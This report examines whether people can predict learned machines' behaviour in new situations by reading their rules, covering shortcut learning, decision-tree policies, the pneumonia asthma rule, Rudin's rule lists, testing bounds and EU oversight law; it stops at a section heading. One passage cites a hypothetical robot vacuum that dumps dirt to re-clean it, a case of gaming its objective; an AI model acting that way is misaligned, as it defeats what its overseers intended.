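# Can people predict what a machine will do in new situations by reading its rules?

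## What it means to predict a machine from its rules

Many machines now act on rules that nobody wrote by hand. Engineers collect examples of a task, and a learning algorithm adjusts a program until its outputs fit the examples. The finished program may then read X-rays, steer a robot or answer questions. Engineers test it by running it on more examples and counting the mistakes, but the test covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include, and a machine in use may well meet others. One proposed safeguard is to have people read the machine's rules and work out what it will do in cases nobody has tried. Research on making machines understandable to people is called interpretability.

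The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, concludes that scores on standard tests do not reliably predict behaviour in the real world, and that testing before release cannot anticipate every way of failing. Whether reading a machine's rules can fill the gaps these tests leave is a separate question, and discussing it requires defining some terms.

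### Training data, test sets and novel situations

A machine learns from examples called its training data. Engineers keep back other examples, called the test set, and the machine's score on these is its test-set performance. Researchers typically make the two sets by splitting one pool of examples at random (Lipton, 2016, *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*), so the test examples are new to the machine but come from the same source as the training data. A novel, or "out-of-distribution", situation is a case unlike those in either set.

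A machine can do well on the test set and badly in a new situation because it has learned a shortcut, a rule that works on the training and test data for a reason that need not hold elsewhere. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights that training adjusts) to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve that task: judging by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. All three also work on test pictures with the same layout, so those pictures could not reveal which rule the network had learned. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape,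 the network did no better than random guessing, which showed that it had been judging by position.

That network is six years old and tiny, but newer language models have the same problem. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied language models on problems that break down into smaller problems. Models that could see all of their earlier working did well on problems like the training ones, but their performance collapsed on problems that needed only modestly longer working.

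Predicting a machine that acts means predicting its policy, the complete mapping from the situations it perceives to the actions it takes. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) describes how a policy operates in a loop. At each step the machine observes the state of its surroundings, the policy yields an action, the action changes the surroundings, and the machine observes the result. Some policies use the whole history of observations rather than only the latest one, and *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Verma, Murali and colleagues, 2018) defines the term this way.

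### What readable rules look like

In this report, a rule is a human-readable statement of what a machine does under given conditions. The simplest form is the if-then list, which a person reads from the top until a condition holds. For example, a hypothetical heater might follow this list: if the window is open, switch off; otherwise, if the room is below 18 degrees, switch on; otherwise, switch off. Because the window condition comes first, the heater stays off when the window is open, even if the room is at 5 degrees.

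In a decision tree, each fork tests a condition and each path ends in a "leaf" that gives an action. For a cart that must balance a pole, a tree might first test whether the pole leans right. If it doesn't, the action is to push left. If it does, the tree tests whether the pole is already swinging back fast, and the action is to push left if it is and right if it isn't. This invented tree has three leaves. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) cut a working tree for the same task down to six leaves. But they let their trees start with as many as 1,024, and they insist that a policy must be "compact enough to read and simulate, not only explicit in form".

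Short programs can do arithmetic as well. Kohler and colleagues print one for MountainCar, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. From the car's position x and velocity v the program computes three scores:

- push left: 0.969x − 30.830v + 0.575
- coast: −0.205x + 22.592v − 0.63
- push right: −0.763x + 8.237v + 0.054

The car takes the action with the highest score. When it is at rest at x = −0.5, the scores are about 0.09, −0.53 and 0.44, so it pushes right. When it is rolling left at v = −0.03, they are about 1.02, −1.21 and 0.19, so it pushes left. Near the valley floor, the car therefore mostly pushes the way it is already rolling, which produces the rocking motion the exercise requires.

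Reading a machine's rules can also show which inputs don't affect what it does. Verma and colleagues obtained a program to control the accelerator of a simulated racing car. The program had access to 29 sensors but used only two, the car's position across the track and its engine speed. A reader can conclude that a change in any of the other 27 readings won't change the accelerator setting, with more certainty than any number of test laps could provide.

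A logical specification, by contrast, states which behaviours a machine is allowed or required to produce, and it need not specify a single action. A common notation for robots is signal temporal logic, which *ReasonSTL* (2026) describes as a formal language for properties of a system's trace over time. Its two most useful operators are G, "always", and F, "eventually", each with a time window. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) quotes a formula from the literature that contains the clause G[470,491](z < 1.69). This clause requires the quantity z to stay below 1.69 at every step from 470 to 491, a condition that countless different paths satisfy.

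### Two braking rules

In an invented example, a warehouse cart has a laser that measures distance and a camera that detects bright reflections. While engineers recorded the data, everyone working in the warehouse wore a reflective vest, which the camera can detect from five metres. Nothing except these workers stood in the cart's way. Two candidate rules emerge from this data.

Rule A: if the laser measures an object less than five metres ahead, brake; otherwise drive on.

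Rule B: if the camera registers a bright reflection, brake; otherwise drive on.

| Situation | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty aisle | drives on | drives on |
| Worker in a vest, 12 metres ahead | drives on | drives on |
| Worker in a vest, 4 metres ahead | brakes | brakes |
| Visitor in a dark coat, 3 metres ahead (never tried) | brakes | drives on |

Suppose the test set holds 1,000 moments from the recordings and both rules get all of them right. If a rule erred at a rate p on moments like these, the chance of 1,000 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)^1000, which falls below 5 per cent once p passes about 0.3 per cent. A tester can therefore be fairly confident that each rule errs less than three times in a thousand in that warehouse, among those people. The tester couldn't get this figure from the wording of the rules alone, because it depends on how often each situation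 comes up.

The same figure holds for both rules, but the machine runs over the visitor under only one of them. Guarantees from learning theory have the same limit. Yang and colleagues give a standard guarantee for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the rule's error rate is at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n, where L is the length of the rule in bits and n is the number of training examples. More examples and shorter rules both tighten the bound, but it covers only the error rate on cases from the same source as the training data. Yang and colleagues point out that two rules can both fit the training data and have comparable guarantees, yet give different results on cases from elsewhere.

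A reader can find the difference in rule B without running a trial. The rule mentions a reflection but no distance, so a reader who knows that visitors come through without vests can foresee the collision. The reader has to think of the visitors, though, because the rule doesn't mention them. Reading rule A isn't enough to show that it is safe, either. Laser light can pass through glass, so the cart may not brake for a glass door, and a person needs to know about lasers as well as the rule to predict that.

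### Three kinds of prediction

Saying that the cart will brake predicts one action. To make that prediction, a reader needs the rule, the situation and time to work through the steps. This may be possible even with a large decision tree, because the reader follows only one path. In a balanced tree with 1,024 leaves, the reader reaches an action after ten questions. Lipton pointed out this difference between the work of computing one output and the size of the whole model. Kohler and colleagues measure the two separately, using running time for the work and length in bytes for the size.

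Predicting how a long sequence of actions turns out is harder, because each action changes the situation for the next. Suppose a cart follows rule A and its brakes slow it by one metre per second every second. At two metres per second, it stops within two metres. At four metres per second, it needs eight metres to stop but starts to brake only five metres from the person, so it hits them. The prediction "it will brake" was correct both times. In longer tasks, the outcome can be difficult to guess from the rules at all. Ringer and Tokic pruned a decision tree that lands a simulated spacecraft, re-running it to score each candidate cut. The average score was 236.5 with 1,024 leaves, 137.9 with 116 and 206.4 with 32. Scores varied widely from run to run, so the exact ordering is weak evidence, but a reader who expected the score to fall steadily as the tree shrank would have been wrong.

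Reading a specification can involve a different task, judging whether every behaviour it permits is acceptable. Siu and colleagues tested this by showing participants a game of capture-the-flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements, then asking whether the specification guaranteed a win. It was valid only if every plan that satisfied it brought the flag home and kept clear of the red players, so a single losing plan made it invalid, even if other plans won. A specification was also invalid if no plan satisfied it. Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average.

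People can easily confuse these tasks when they call a machine "predictable". Someone who can trace a single action through a tree has not shown that the machine will finish its job safely, and is even further from showing that everything a specification allows is harmless.

### Measuring prediction

Researchers call success at prediction simulatability. Under Lipton's strict definition, a model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the model and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still uses a similar definition. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, measure simulatability by how accurately a person can predict a machine's output on new inputs. Their measure is more useful for questions of safety, since people may fail to predict a model's output even if somebody could trace its calculations in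 principle.

Experimenters test this kind of prediction in two ways. In forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, as Hase and Bansal ran it, the person sees an input, the output and an explanation, then predicts the output for a changed version of the input. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) originally proposed a version in which people name the change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal altered it because their form is easier to run at scale. Suppose a cart running on rule B brakes for a worker, and its makers give the explanation "person ahead". Anyone who trusted that explanation would predict that the cart would still brake if the same worker took off the vest, but it would not.

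### Which rules, and checked against what

That explanation failed because it did not state the rule the cart ran on. Sometimes the computer executes the same rules that people read. In other cases, people read surrogate rules, which researchers fit afterwards to imitate another model, often a neural network. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the surrogate rules and the model agree. Ringer and Tokic's trees began as imitations of neural networks, and on a simulated running robot the tree scored 5,023 while its network scored 8,898. The tree gives the rules of the running machine only if the operator installs it in place of the network. High fidelity does not remove this problem, because it depends on which inputs were compared. On the warehouse recordings, rule A would have 100 per cent fidelity as a surrogate for a cart that runs on rule B.

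Even a reader with the right rules needs something to compare them with. Verification is checking that a machine meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification, or the machine, does what people intended. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) phrases these as the questions "did I build the system right?" and "did I build the right system?" *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) illustrates the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner whose task is to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up again. This fully meets the requirement, but the requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

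Verification can be done by proof. Russell and colleagues give the general form of such a theorem: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, the behaviour satisfies certain requirements. The assumptions may be false in the real world, and the requirements may be the wrong ones. No proof can rule out wrong requirements, since nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check them against. Validation therefore depends on human judgement, and the case for readable rules rests largely on the hope that they improve this judgement.

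The question is whether people who read a machine's rules can predict what it will do in new situations accurately enough to rely on the prediction. One answer is that overseers must read the rules, because nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail, and a person who sees the reasoning can check whether it is sound. Another is that wide testing is enough if the tests closely resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes such a method, which tests a new language model on a representative range of conversations before its release. A third is that readable rules do not make behaviour foreseeable, because people can read every rule and still fail to see what the rules imply.

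## The view that overseers must read the rules

The case for reading a machine's rules starts from a limit of testing that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe: for complex tasks, a whole system is almost never completely testable. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Tests sample only some of the situations a machine will meet.
2. Different rules can pass the same tests.
3. What the machine does in the situations left out depends on which of those rules it follows.
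4. So an overseer who wants the machine to act as intended must check the rule against the intention.

The premises are hard to dispute. The two braking rules fit all three, and so does a real program that played the video game Pong well by tracking the opponent's paddle rather than the ball. The conclusion is less secure, because an overseer could instead add the missing tests or keep the machine away from unfamiliar situations. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves exempt machines whose mistakes have no serious consequences, and machines that people have studied and used long enough to trust. Their examples include postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. The view therefore applies to machines that do consequential work in conditions nobody has fully listed.

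### The pneumonia rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts a real case from the 1990s. A hospital study compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one set of patients the network scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple method that adds up weighted facts about the patient. On another set the network led by only about 0.02.

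Another method in the study learned if-then rules, which were less accurate than the networks but which people could read. One rule assigned a lower risk of dying from pneumonia to patients with a history of asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The model was meant to help decide whom to admit, so a hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher.

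The asthma rule is a shortcut that works only while hospitals treat asthmatics aggressively, and following the model's advice would have ended that treatment. The test set could not expose the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. Deleting the rule might even have lowered the test score. A trial could have exposed the problem, but only by keeping some asthmatics out of hospital, and Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect unbiased data is usually unethical. Reading the rule let the researchers find the problem without withholding care from patients.

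The researchers assumed that the neural network had also learned from the same data that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without asthmatics or removing asthma from its inputs, but they set it aside because they couldn't tell what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, in which case the network's predictions might have led doctors to send them home too. The researchers used logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could find the weight on asthma and change it.

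Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of readable model on data from the same study, covering 14,199 patients and 46 facts about each. The model computes a risk score:

score = baseline + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Each fᵢ is a graph showing how much one fact, such as age, adds to or subtracts from the score. Each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of facts. The probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of −2.2 means about 10 per cent, and a fact that adds one point raises this to about 23 per cent. The pneumonia model has 56 such terms, few enough for a doctor to go through.

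The asthma pattern turned up again, along with two similar ones that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. A later paper, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that the researchers believed the 1990s network had learned such patterns about chest pain and heart disease. Nobody knew at the time, because the rule-learning method had produced no rules about either. This supports the decision to set the network aside, and it also means that reading one model's rules had revealed only part of what another model had probably learned.

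The newer model, GA2M, is readable with little or no loss of accuracy. The table gives the AUC figures that Caruana and colleagues report for pneumonia and for predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. GAM is the same kind of model without the pairs. Random forests and LogitBoost combine too many decision trees for a person to follow.

| Model | Readable | Pneumonia deaths | Return within 30 days |
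|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | yes | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| GAM | yes | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | yes | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |
| Random forests | no | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| LogitBoost | no | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |

"Readable" in the last column needs qualifying, because the 30-day model has more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues accept that experts cannot examine so many carefully. Instead, they looked at three patients and, for each one, the six terms that added most to the predicted risk. This helps explain a decision about a particular patient, but is much less useful for predicting what the model will predict for a new kind of patient.

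Reading the pneumonia model also revealed a gap in its data. The graph for heart rate barely changed between 40 and 120 beats per minute, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate in that range. The data contained a zero for every rate that staff had judged normal or had not measured. If another hospital entered an actual rate of 75, the model would rely on a part of the graph that was not based on any patients' data. A person who has seen the graph can foresee this problem before such a patient arrives.

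The case has limits as evidence. The hospitals never deployed the network, so nobody knows how many patients it would have harmed. The asthma rule also stood out because it contradicted what doctors already knew, and they might have missed a wrong rule that sounded plausible. Reading a rule also doesn't settle whether it is wrong, because that depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. They want to know how patients fare under the care they actually receive, and the asthma rule is correct for that purpose.

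### Michie's human window

Doctors could judge the asthma rule because it was short and used their own terms. Donald Michie, a pioneer of machine intelligence at the University of Edinburgh, had been asking for rules of this kind since the early 1980s. He called what a human mind can follow the "human window", a phrase in the subtitle of his *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning* (1982). In *The Creative Computer*, a book for general readers, Michie and Johnston (1984) argued that engineers had designed computers to make the best use of the hardware and should now design them to be comprehensible. They warned that systems people could not follow would become impossible to control.

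Some of their evidence came from industrial accidents and failures. In the first minutes of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, between 100 and 200 alarms went off, and the commission that investigated blamed the operators' mistakes on confusion. At a highly automated Dutch steel mill, operators who didn't understand the control programs stood back and intervened late, and output fell below that of mills with traditional controls. These cases show that operators need to understand what a machine is doing, but they are weaker evidence that operators need to read its rules, because better displays might have been enough.

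Their chess example is more relevant. Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories had computed the best move in each of the about four million positions of one ending, king and queen against king and rook, and stored the moves in a table. With best play, the queen's side wins from nearly all of these positions. In 1977 two International Masters played the queen's side against Thompson's program and failed to win after many attempts, although every position they faced was winning. The program kept separating its king from its rook, which chess players learn never to do. When the masters asked about its strategy, Thompson could only answer that the move was in the table.

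Each entry in that table was an explicit rule giving the move for one position. But the masters lacked a description in terms of aims and threats that would have let them anticipate the next move. Michie's requirement is therefore stricter than a demand for explicit rules, and if-then rules that a program had learned from examples could fail it too. In a thesis on learning rules for chess endings, Alen Shapiro reports that such rules had tended to be opaque to their users. He developed a more structured method to produce rules that people could understand.

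Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, judges rules by whether the expert who will use them can understand them and check them mentally. He describes a University of Illinois project in which a program learned rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases from 307 diseased plants, then misdiagnosed only one of 376 new ones. A plant pathologist's own rules were right 83 per cent of the time, or 93 per cent after he revised them. The pathologist adopted the program's rules as his own reference material, which shows that an expert can find learned rules both usable and better than his own. The project didn't test whether he could have foreseen the rules' mistakes on a disease outside the original 19.

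### Rudin's case for models that are readable from the start

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, extended the demand to courts and hospitals. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she objects to the common practice of building a "black box", a model too complicated or too secret for people to inspect, and then fitting surrogate rules to explain it. The surrogate rules cannot match the model in every case, because they would then be equivalent to it and nobody would need the black box. If they match it 90 per cent of the time, they are wrong about one case in ten, and a reader doesn't know which.

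Surrogate rules can closely match a model's predictions without showing how the model makes them. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Because both are correlated with race in her data, surrogate rules based on race could imitate the model fairly accurately. A reader of those rules would conclude that changing a prisoner's recorded race would change the prediction, when it would have no effect.

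Her alternative is to run the readable model itself. Courts in the United States were using a proprietary score called COMPAS, which draws on more than 130 factors, to inform decisions about bail and parole. Rudin sets against it a list of rules that a program learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

- if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest within two years;
- otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest;
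- otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest;
- otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS had similar error rates. But a judge can work out from the list what it will predict for someone unlike anyone in the records. For a 75-year-old with four convictions, all from his twenties, the list predicts an arrest because it ignores how long ago the offences were. A judge who sees this can discount the prediction. COMPAS similarly ignores the seriousness of the current charge, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

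The list is short by design. The learning program looks for the list with the lowest value of

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only when it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem in general, though the program solved this one in under a minute.

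Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Her evidence is mostly about tables of data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of arrests, and the figures of Caruana and colleagues fit her claim. She accepts that neural networks brought large gains in recognising images, where even defining a readable model is harder. For machines that act, insisting on readable rules can mean accepting much worse performance. On the simulated running robot that Ringer and Tokic tested in 2026, the decision tree's score was little more than half the neural network's.

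One of Rudin's medical examples is also evidence both for and against her view. Researchers found that a neural network for reading X-rays had picked up on the word "portable" in the images, which identifies the equipment, not the illness. She argues that a readable model would have exposed this. Perhaps it would have, but the researchers noticed the shortcut without one.

### From readable to predictable

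Much of Rudin's argument concerns spotting errors and disputing decisions. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a later robotics study by a team that included Siu, sets a stricter standard. Hurley and colleagues distinguish perceiving what a system does, comprehending it and predicting it, and they argue that validation requires a strong ability to predict. Someone who understands every symbol of a robot's specification but cannot foresee the behaviour it permits cannot tell whether that behaviour is what people want. Their participants found validation difficult, so the study does not show that people can meet this standard.

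Ward makes a related distinction in *Interpretability requirements*, guidance for engineers of safety-critical systems written for the Assuring Autonomy International Programme. One project may need to explain accidents after they happen, perhaps for legal reasons. Another may be unable to tolerate any accident, and may therefore prioritize transparency that lets people predict what the model will do. An explanation that satisfies an accident inquiry may be useless for prediction, because it can cover a single event without showing how the machine would have acted in different circumstances.

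### What the law asks of overseers

European Union law requires less than this. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act obliges developers of "high-risk" systems to make them transparent enough for deployers, the organisations that use them, to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The European Commission's *Article 13* gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after amendments called the Digital Omnibus. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13*, the duty will take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and policing, and on 2 August 2028 for systems under Annex I, which covers products such as medical devices.

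Article 14, on human oversight, follows the same timetable. The law firm Taylor Wessing lists it among the duties of developers, who must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The version the EU adopted in 2024 requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. An operator could do all this with good instructions and a stop button, without reading the system's rules.

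The Act comes closest to Rudin's position in its preamble. *Recital 72*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, says that high-risk systems should be designed to enable deployers "to understand how the AI system works". But recitals guide how a law is interpreted and do not create duties. This one goes on to describe instructions for use that set out a system's capabilities and limits, which a developer can write even for a neural network that nobody can read.

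Rudin had made a similar complaint about the EU's earlier data protection law. She read the law as requiring only an explanation of an automated decision, and thought it unclear whether the explanation had to be accurate. She suggested a rule that would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs equally well. She also suggested a weaker rule, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act contain neither rule.

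The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons (Directive 3000.09, January 2023 version) requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for training, realistic testing, and controls that trained operators can readily understand. Like the EU's articles, it requires an informed operator but not readable rules.

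### What the view must show

Reading a machine's rules helps an overseer only if the machine follows them. The logistic regression in the pneumonia study meets this condition, because the researchers read and corrected the weights that the model used. But they drew their conclusion about the neural network from a different model's rules. The inference was reasonable, but they could not learn from it what else the network had learned. For a machine that runs on a neural network, supporters of the view have to show either that a readable model can replace the network or that people can read the network itself.

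People must also be able to work out what the rules imply. They can do this quickly with one rule about asthma or four lines about arrests. But two chess masters lost to Thompson's table, and nobody can hold 4,000 terms in mind. Reading stops being enough for prediction somewhere between these sizes, and only experiments with people can show where. The experiments must use situations that the readers haven't seen, because a person can learn how a machine behaves in familiar cases without understanding its rules.

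Finally, reading has to reveal something that testing would have missed, or would have found only with more effort or harm. The asthma rule meets this condition because exposing it through testing would have meant withholding care from sick people. The warehouse cart is a weaker case because an engineer who thinks of visitors without vests can send a dummy in a dark coat down the aisle and learn more than the wording of the rule would reveal. Reading helps there only if the word "reflection" makes the engineer think of the visitors.

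## The view that wide testing is enough

An engineer who sends a dummy in a dark coat down the warehouse aisle finds out what the cart does without reading its rules. People who favour testing want overseers to test every machine this way under as many realistic conditions as they can, approve it only for uses in which it has performed well, and keep watching it afterwards. They accept that the rules determine the behaviour, but claim that a good record can justify trust even when nobody can explain why the machine performs well.

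### Medicine's unexplained treatments

Doctors already judge drugs by their results. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they are still uncertain why lithium steadies mood. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, add paracetamol, which researchers still do not fully understand after decades of use. They say people trust such drugs because of large clinical trials and the institutions that back them. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls the general position reliabilism and cites the philosopher Alex John London among its defenders. Grote describes it as an argument from consistency: learned models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions, so some kinds of opacity are acceptable.

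Medicine also shows the danger of relying on a plausible explanation instead of a test. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy, on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. In a separate trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because these people developed lung cancer and died at higher rates than the comparison group. An overseer who checked only the reasoning might well have approved both treatments.

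This argument also gives a different reading of the asthma rule. The rule correctly predicted deaths under existing care, but nobody had shown that the pneumonia network could decide whom to admit. A regulator who approved machines for one use at a time, as regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, would have refused to approve the network for admissions until a trial supported that use. This would have protected asthmatics, and any other group with the same problem, even if nobody had found the rule. But the regulator would have had to notice that predicting deaths and choosing admissions are different tasks. In the actual study, the researchers noticed the difference by reading the rule.

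### Trust in a reliable process

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, base the position on a theory of justified belief called computational reliabilism. In their example, a program calculates doses of chemotherapy. A doctor who cannot follow the calculation is still justified in believing that a dose is right if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Evidence of this reliability can include comparisons with known solutions and experimental data, checks that a result is not an artefact of the model, the track record of earlier systems, and the judgement of experts.

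They also argue that an explanation cannot replace this evidence. If a second program draws a decision tree to show how the first reached its diagnosis, the doctor has to trust that the tree is accurate, and the second program may be as opaque as the first. This is a good argument against surrogate rules, which Rudin also rejects. It is much weaker against her four lines about arrests, because those lines are the program that makes the prediction.

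Durán and Jongsma make two concessions that weaken the view as a complete answer. They call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that computational reliabilism does not require it. They also deny that a reliable output is enough to justify acting. If a program correctly finds that a premature baby is at increased risk of a dangerous infection, one doctor may give antibiotics immediately, while another may wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) find some of Durán and Jongsma's arguments compelling but reply that reasons for fear remain.

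### Other ways to reach the same ends

Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020) objects to the demand for readable rules on more general grounds. It argues that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, and that what they want from interpretability is often something else, such as a justification for a decision or an assurance that a system does not discriminate. Interpretability is only one possible way to achieve those ends, but people treat it as the goal. Overseers can pursue the ends directly. For example, a bank's auditor could send the lending program pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers.

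Predicting what a machine will do in an untried case is also a goal, and the argument covers it only if testing can achieve it. Babic and colleagues are more cautious on this point than their main thesis suggests. They hold that people can trust a model they do not understand if it is reliable and there is an acceptable moral justification for how its benefits and harms are distributed. But for critical decisions they still favour linear models and decision trees where feasible. Their main objection is that such models are hard to build for data such as images and text.

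Explanations can also do harm. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current methods are unlikely to do what people hope for in decisions about individual patients. A September 2026 review, *Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, summarises their concern as misleading explanations that create unwarranted confidence. The review itself prioritises evidence of better outcomes in real use over explainability. *Augmentation or erosion?* (October 2026) warns that a persuasive explanation may raise clinicians' trust without helping them tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

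In a made-up case, a program gives 1,000 diagnoses, of which 100 are wrong. Doctors accept 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. After the hospital adds explanations, they accept 95 per cent of the correct ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. Doctors now trust the program more, but the number of wrong diagnoses they accept has doubled from 40 to 80.

The complaint is about explanations fitted after the fact. *Augmentation or erosion?* itself allows a role for models that are readable by design. The dispute is still open even for fitted explanations. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) defend explanations against the criticisms in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

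### What a clean record proves

If testing is to carry the weight, it matters how much a good test record can show. The figure for the two braking rules, less than three errors in a thousand after 1,000 correct answers, is one case of a general formula. For a machine that fails with probability p on each of n independent trials, a tester sets the chance of a clean record to 5 per cent and solves for p:

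(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 0.1 per cent. A machine with a higher failure rate would have less than a one-in-twenty chance of passing all 3,000 trials. If the machine fails once in n trials, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 0.16 per cent for 3,000 trials.

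The tester can calculate this without knowing the rules. If the trials are a random sample of real use, the tester doesn't need a list of possible situations either, because unusual ones turn up in the sample as often as they do in real use. Suppose one in every hundred people who come close to the warehouse cart wears no reflective vest. A cart that follows rule B, and so brakes only for reflections, would hit someone in about 1 per cent of encounters. Its chance of completing 3,000 random encounters without a collision would be 0.99^3000, which is less than one in a trillion. The warehouse recordings were not a random sample.

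Testing gives less assurance about rare failures. A machine that makes 100,000 decisions a day could fail 100 times a day and still be within a bound of 0.1 per cent. To show that it fails less than once in a million decisions, testers would need about three million trials without a failure, and they could not assume the result holds for a new version that behaves differently. The trials must also be independent. If 3,000 recorded moments come from only 30 encounters, and the cart either sees a person throughout an encounter or misses them throughout, the sample size is effectively 30 and the bound is almost 10 per cent.

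### When future cases come from somewhere else

Like the guarantees from learning theory, the bound covers only cases from the same source as the trials. If a share q of future cases comes from elsewhere, the overall failure rate can be as high as

(1 − q) × 3/n + q × r

where r is the failure rate in the situations that the trials left out. The test record places no limit on r. With 3,000 clean trials, q at 1 per cent and r at 100 per cent, the total is about 1.1 per cent, eleven times what the record seemed to promise.

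A robot's earlier test results can stop holding after a change that people would hardly notice. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a policy that folds T-shirts with two robot arms. It succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts from four starting arrangements of the shirt. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight attempts from the same arrangements. If its success rate had still been 65 per cent, the chance of eight failures in a row would have been about 1 in 4,400. That robot belongs to an earlier generation, but in 2026 Yang and colleagues found language models similarly fragile.

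Hospitals face the same difficulty. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's cancer program Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. A program's record at one hospital may therefore be a poor guide to its reliability at another.

The laboratory result also partly supports testing. Because the researchers had recorded the starting arrangements, they needed only eight attempts to discover that something had changed, and they did not need to know the policy's rules. The attempts did not show what caused the change, though, and Kress-Gazit and colleagues refer only to a "suspected distribution shift".

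### Searching for novel situations

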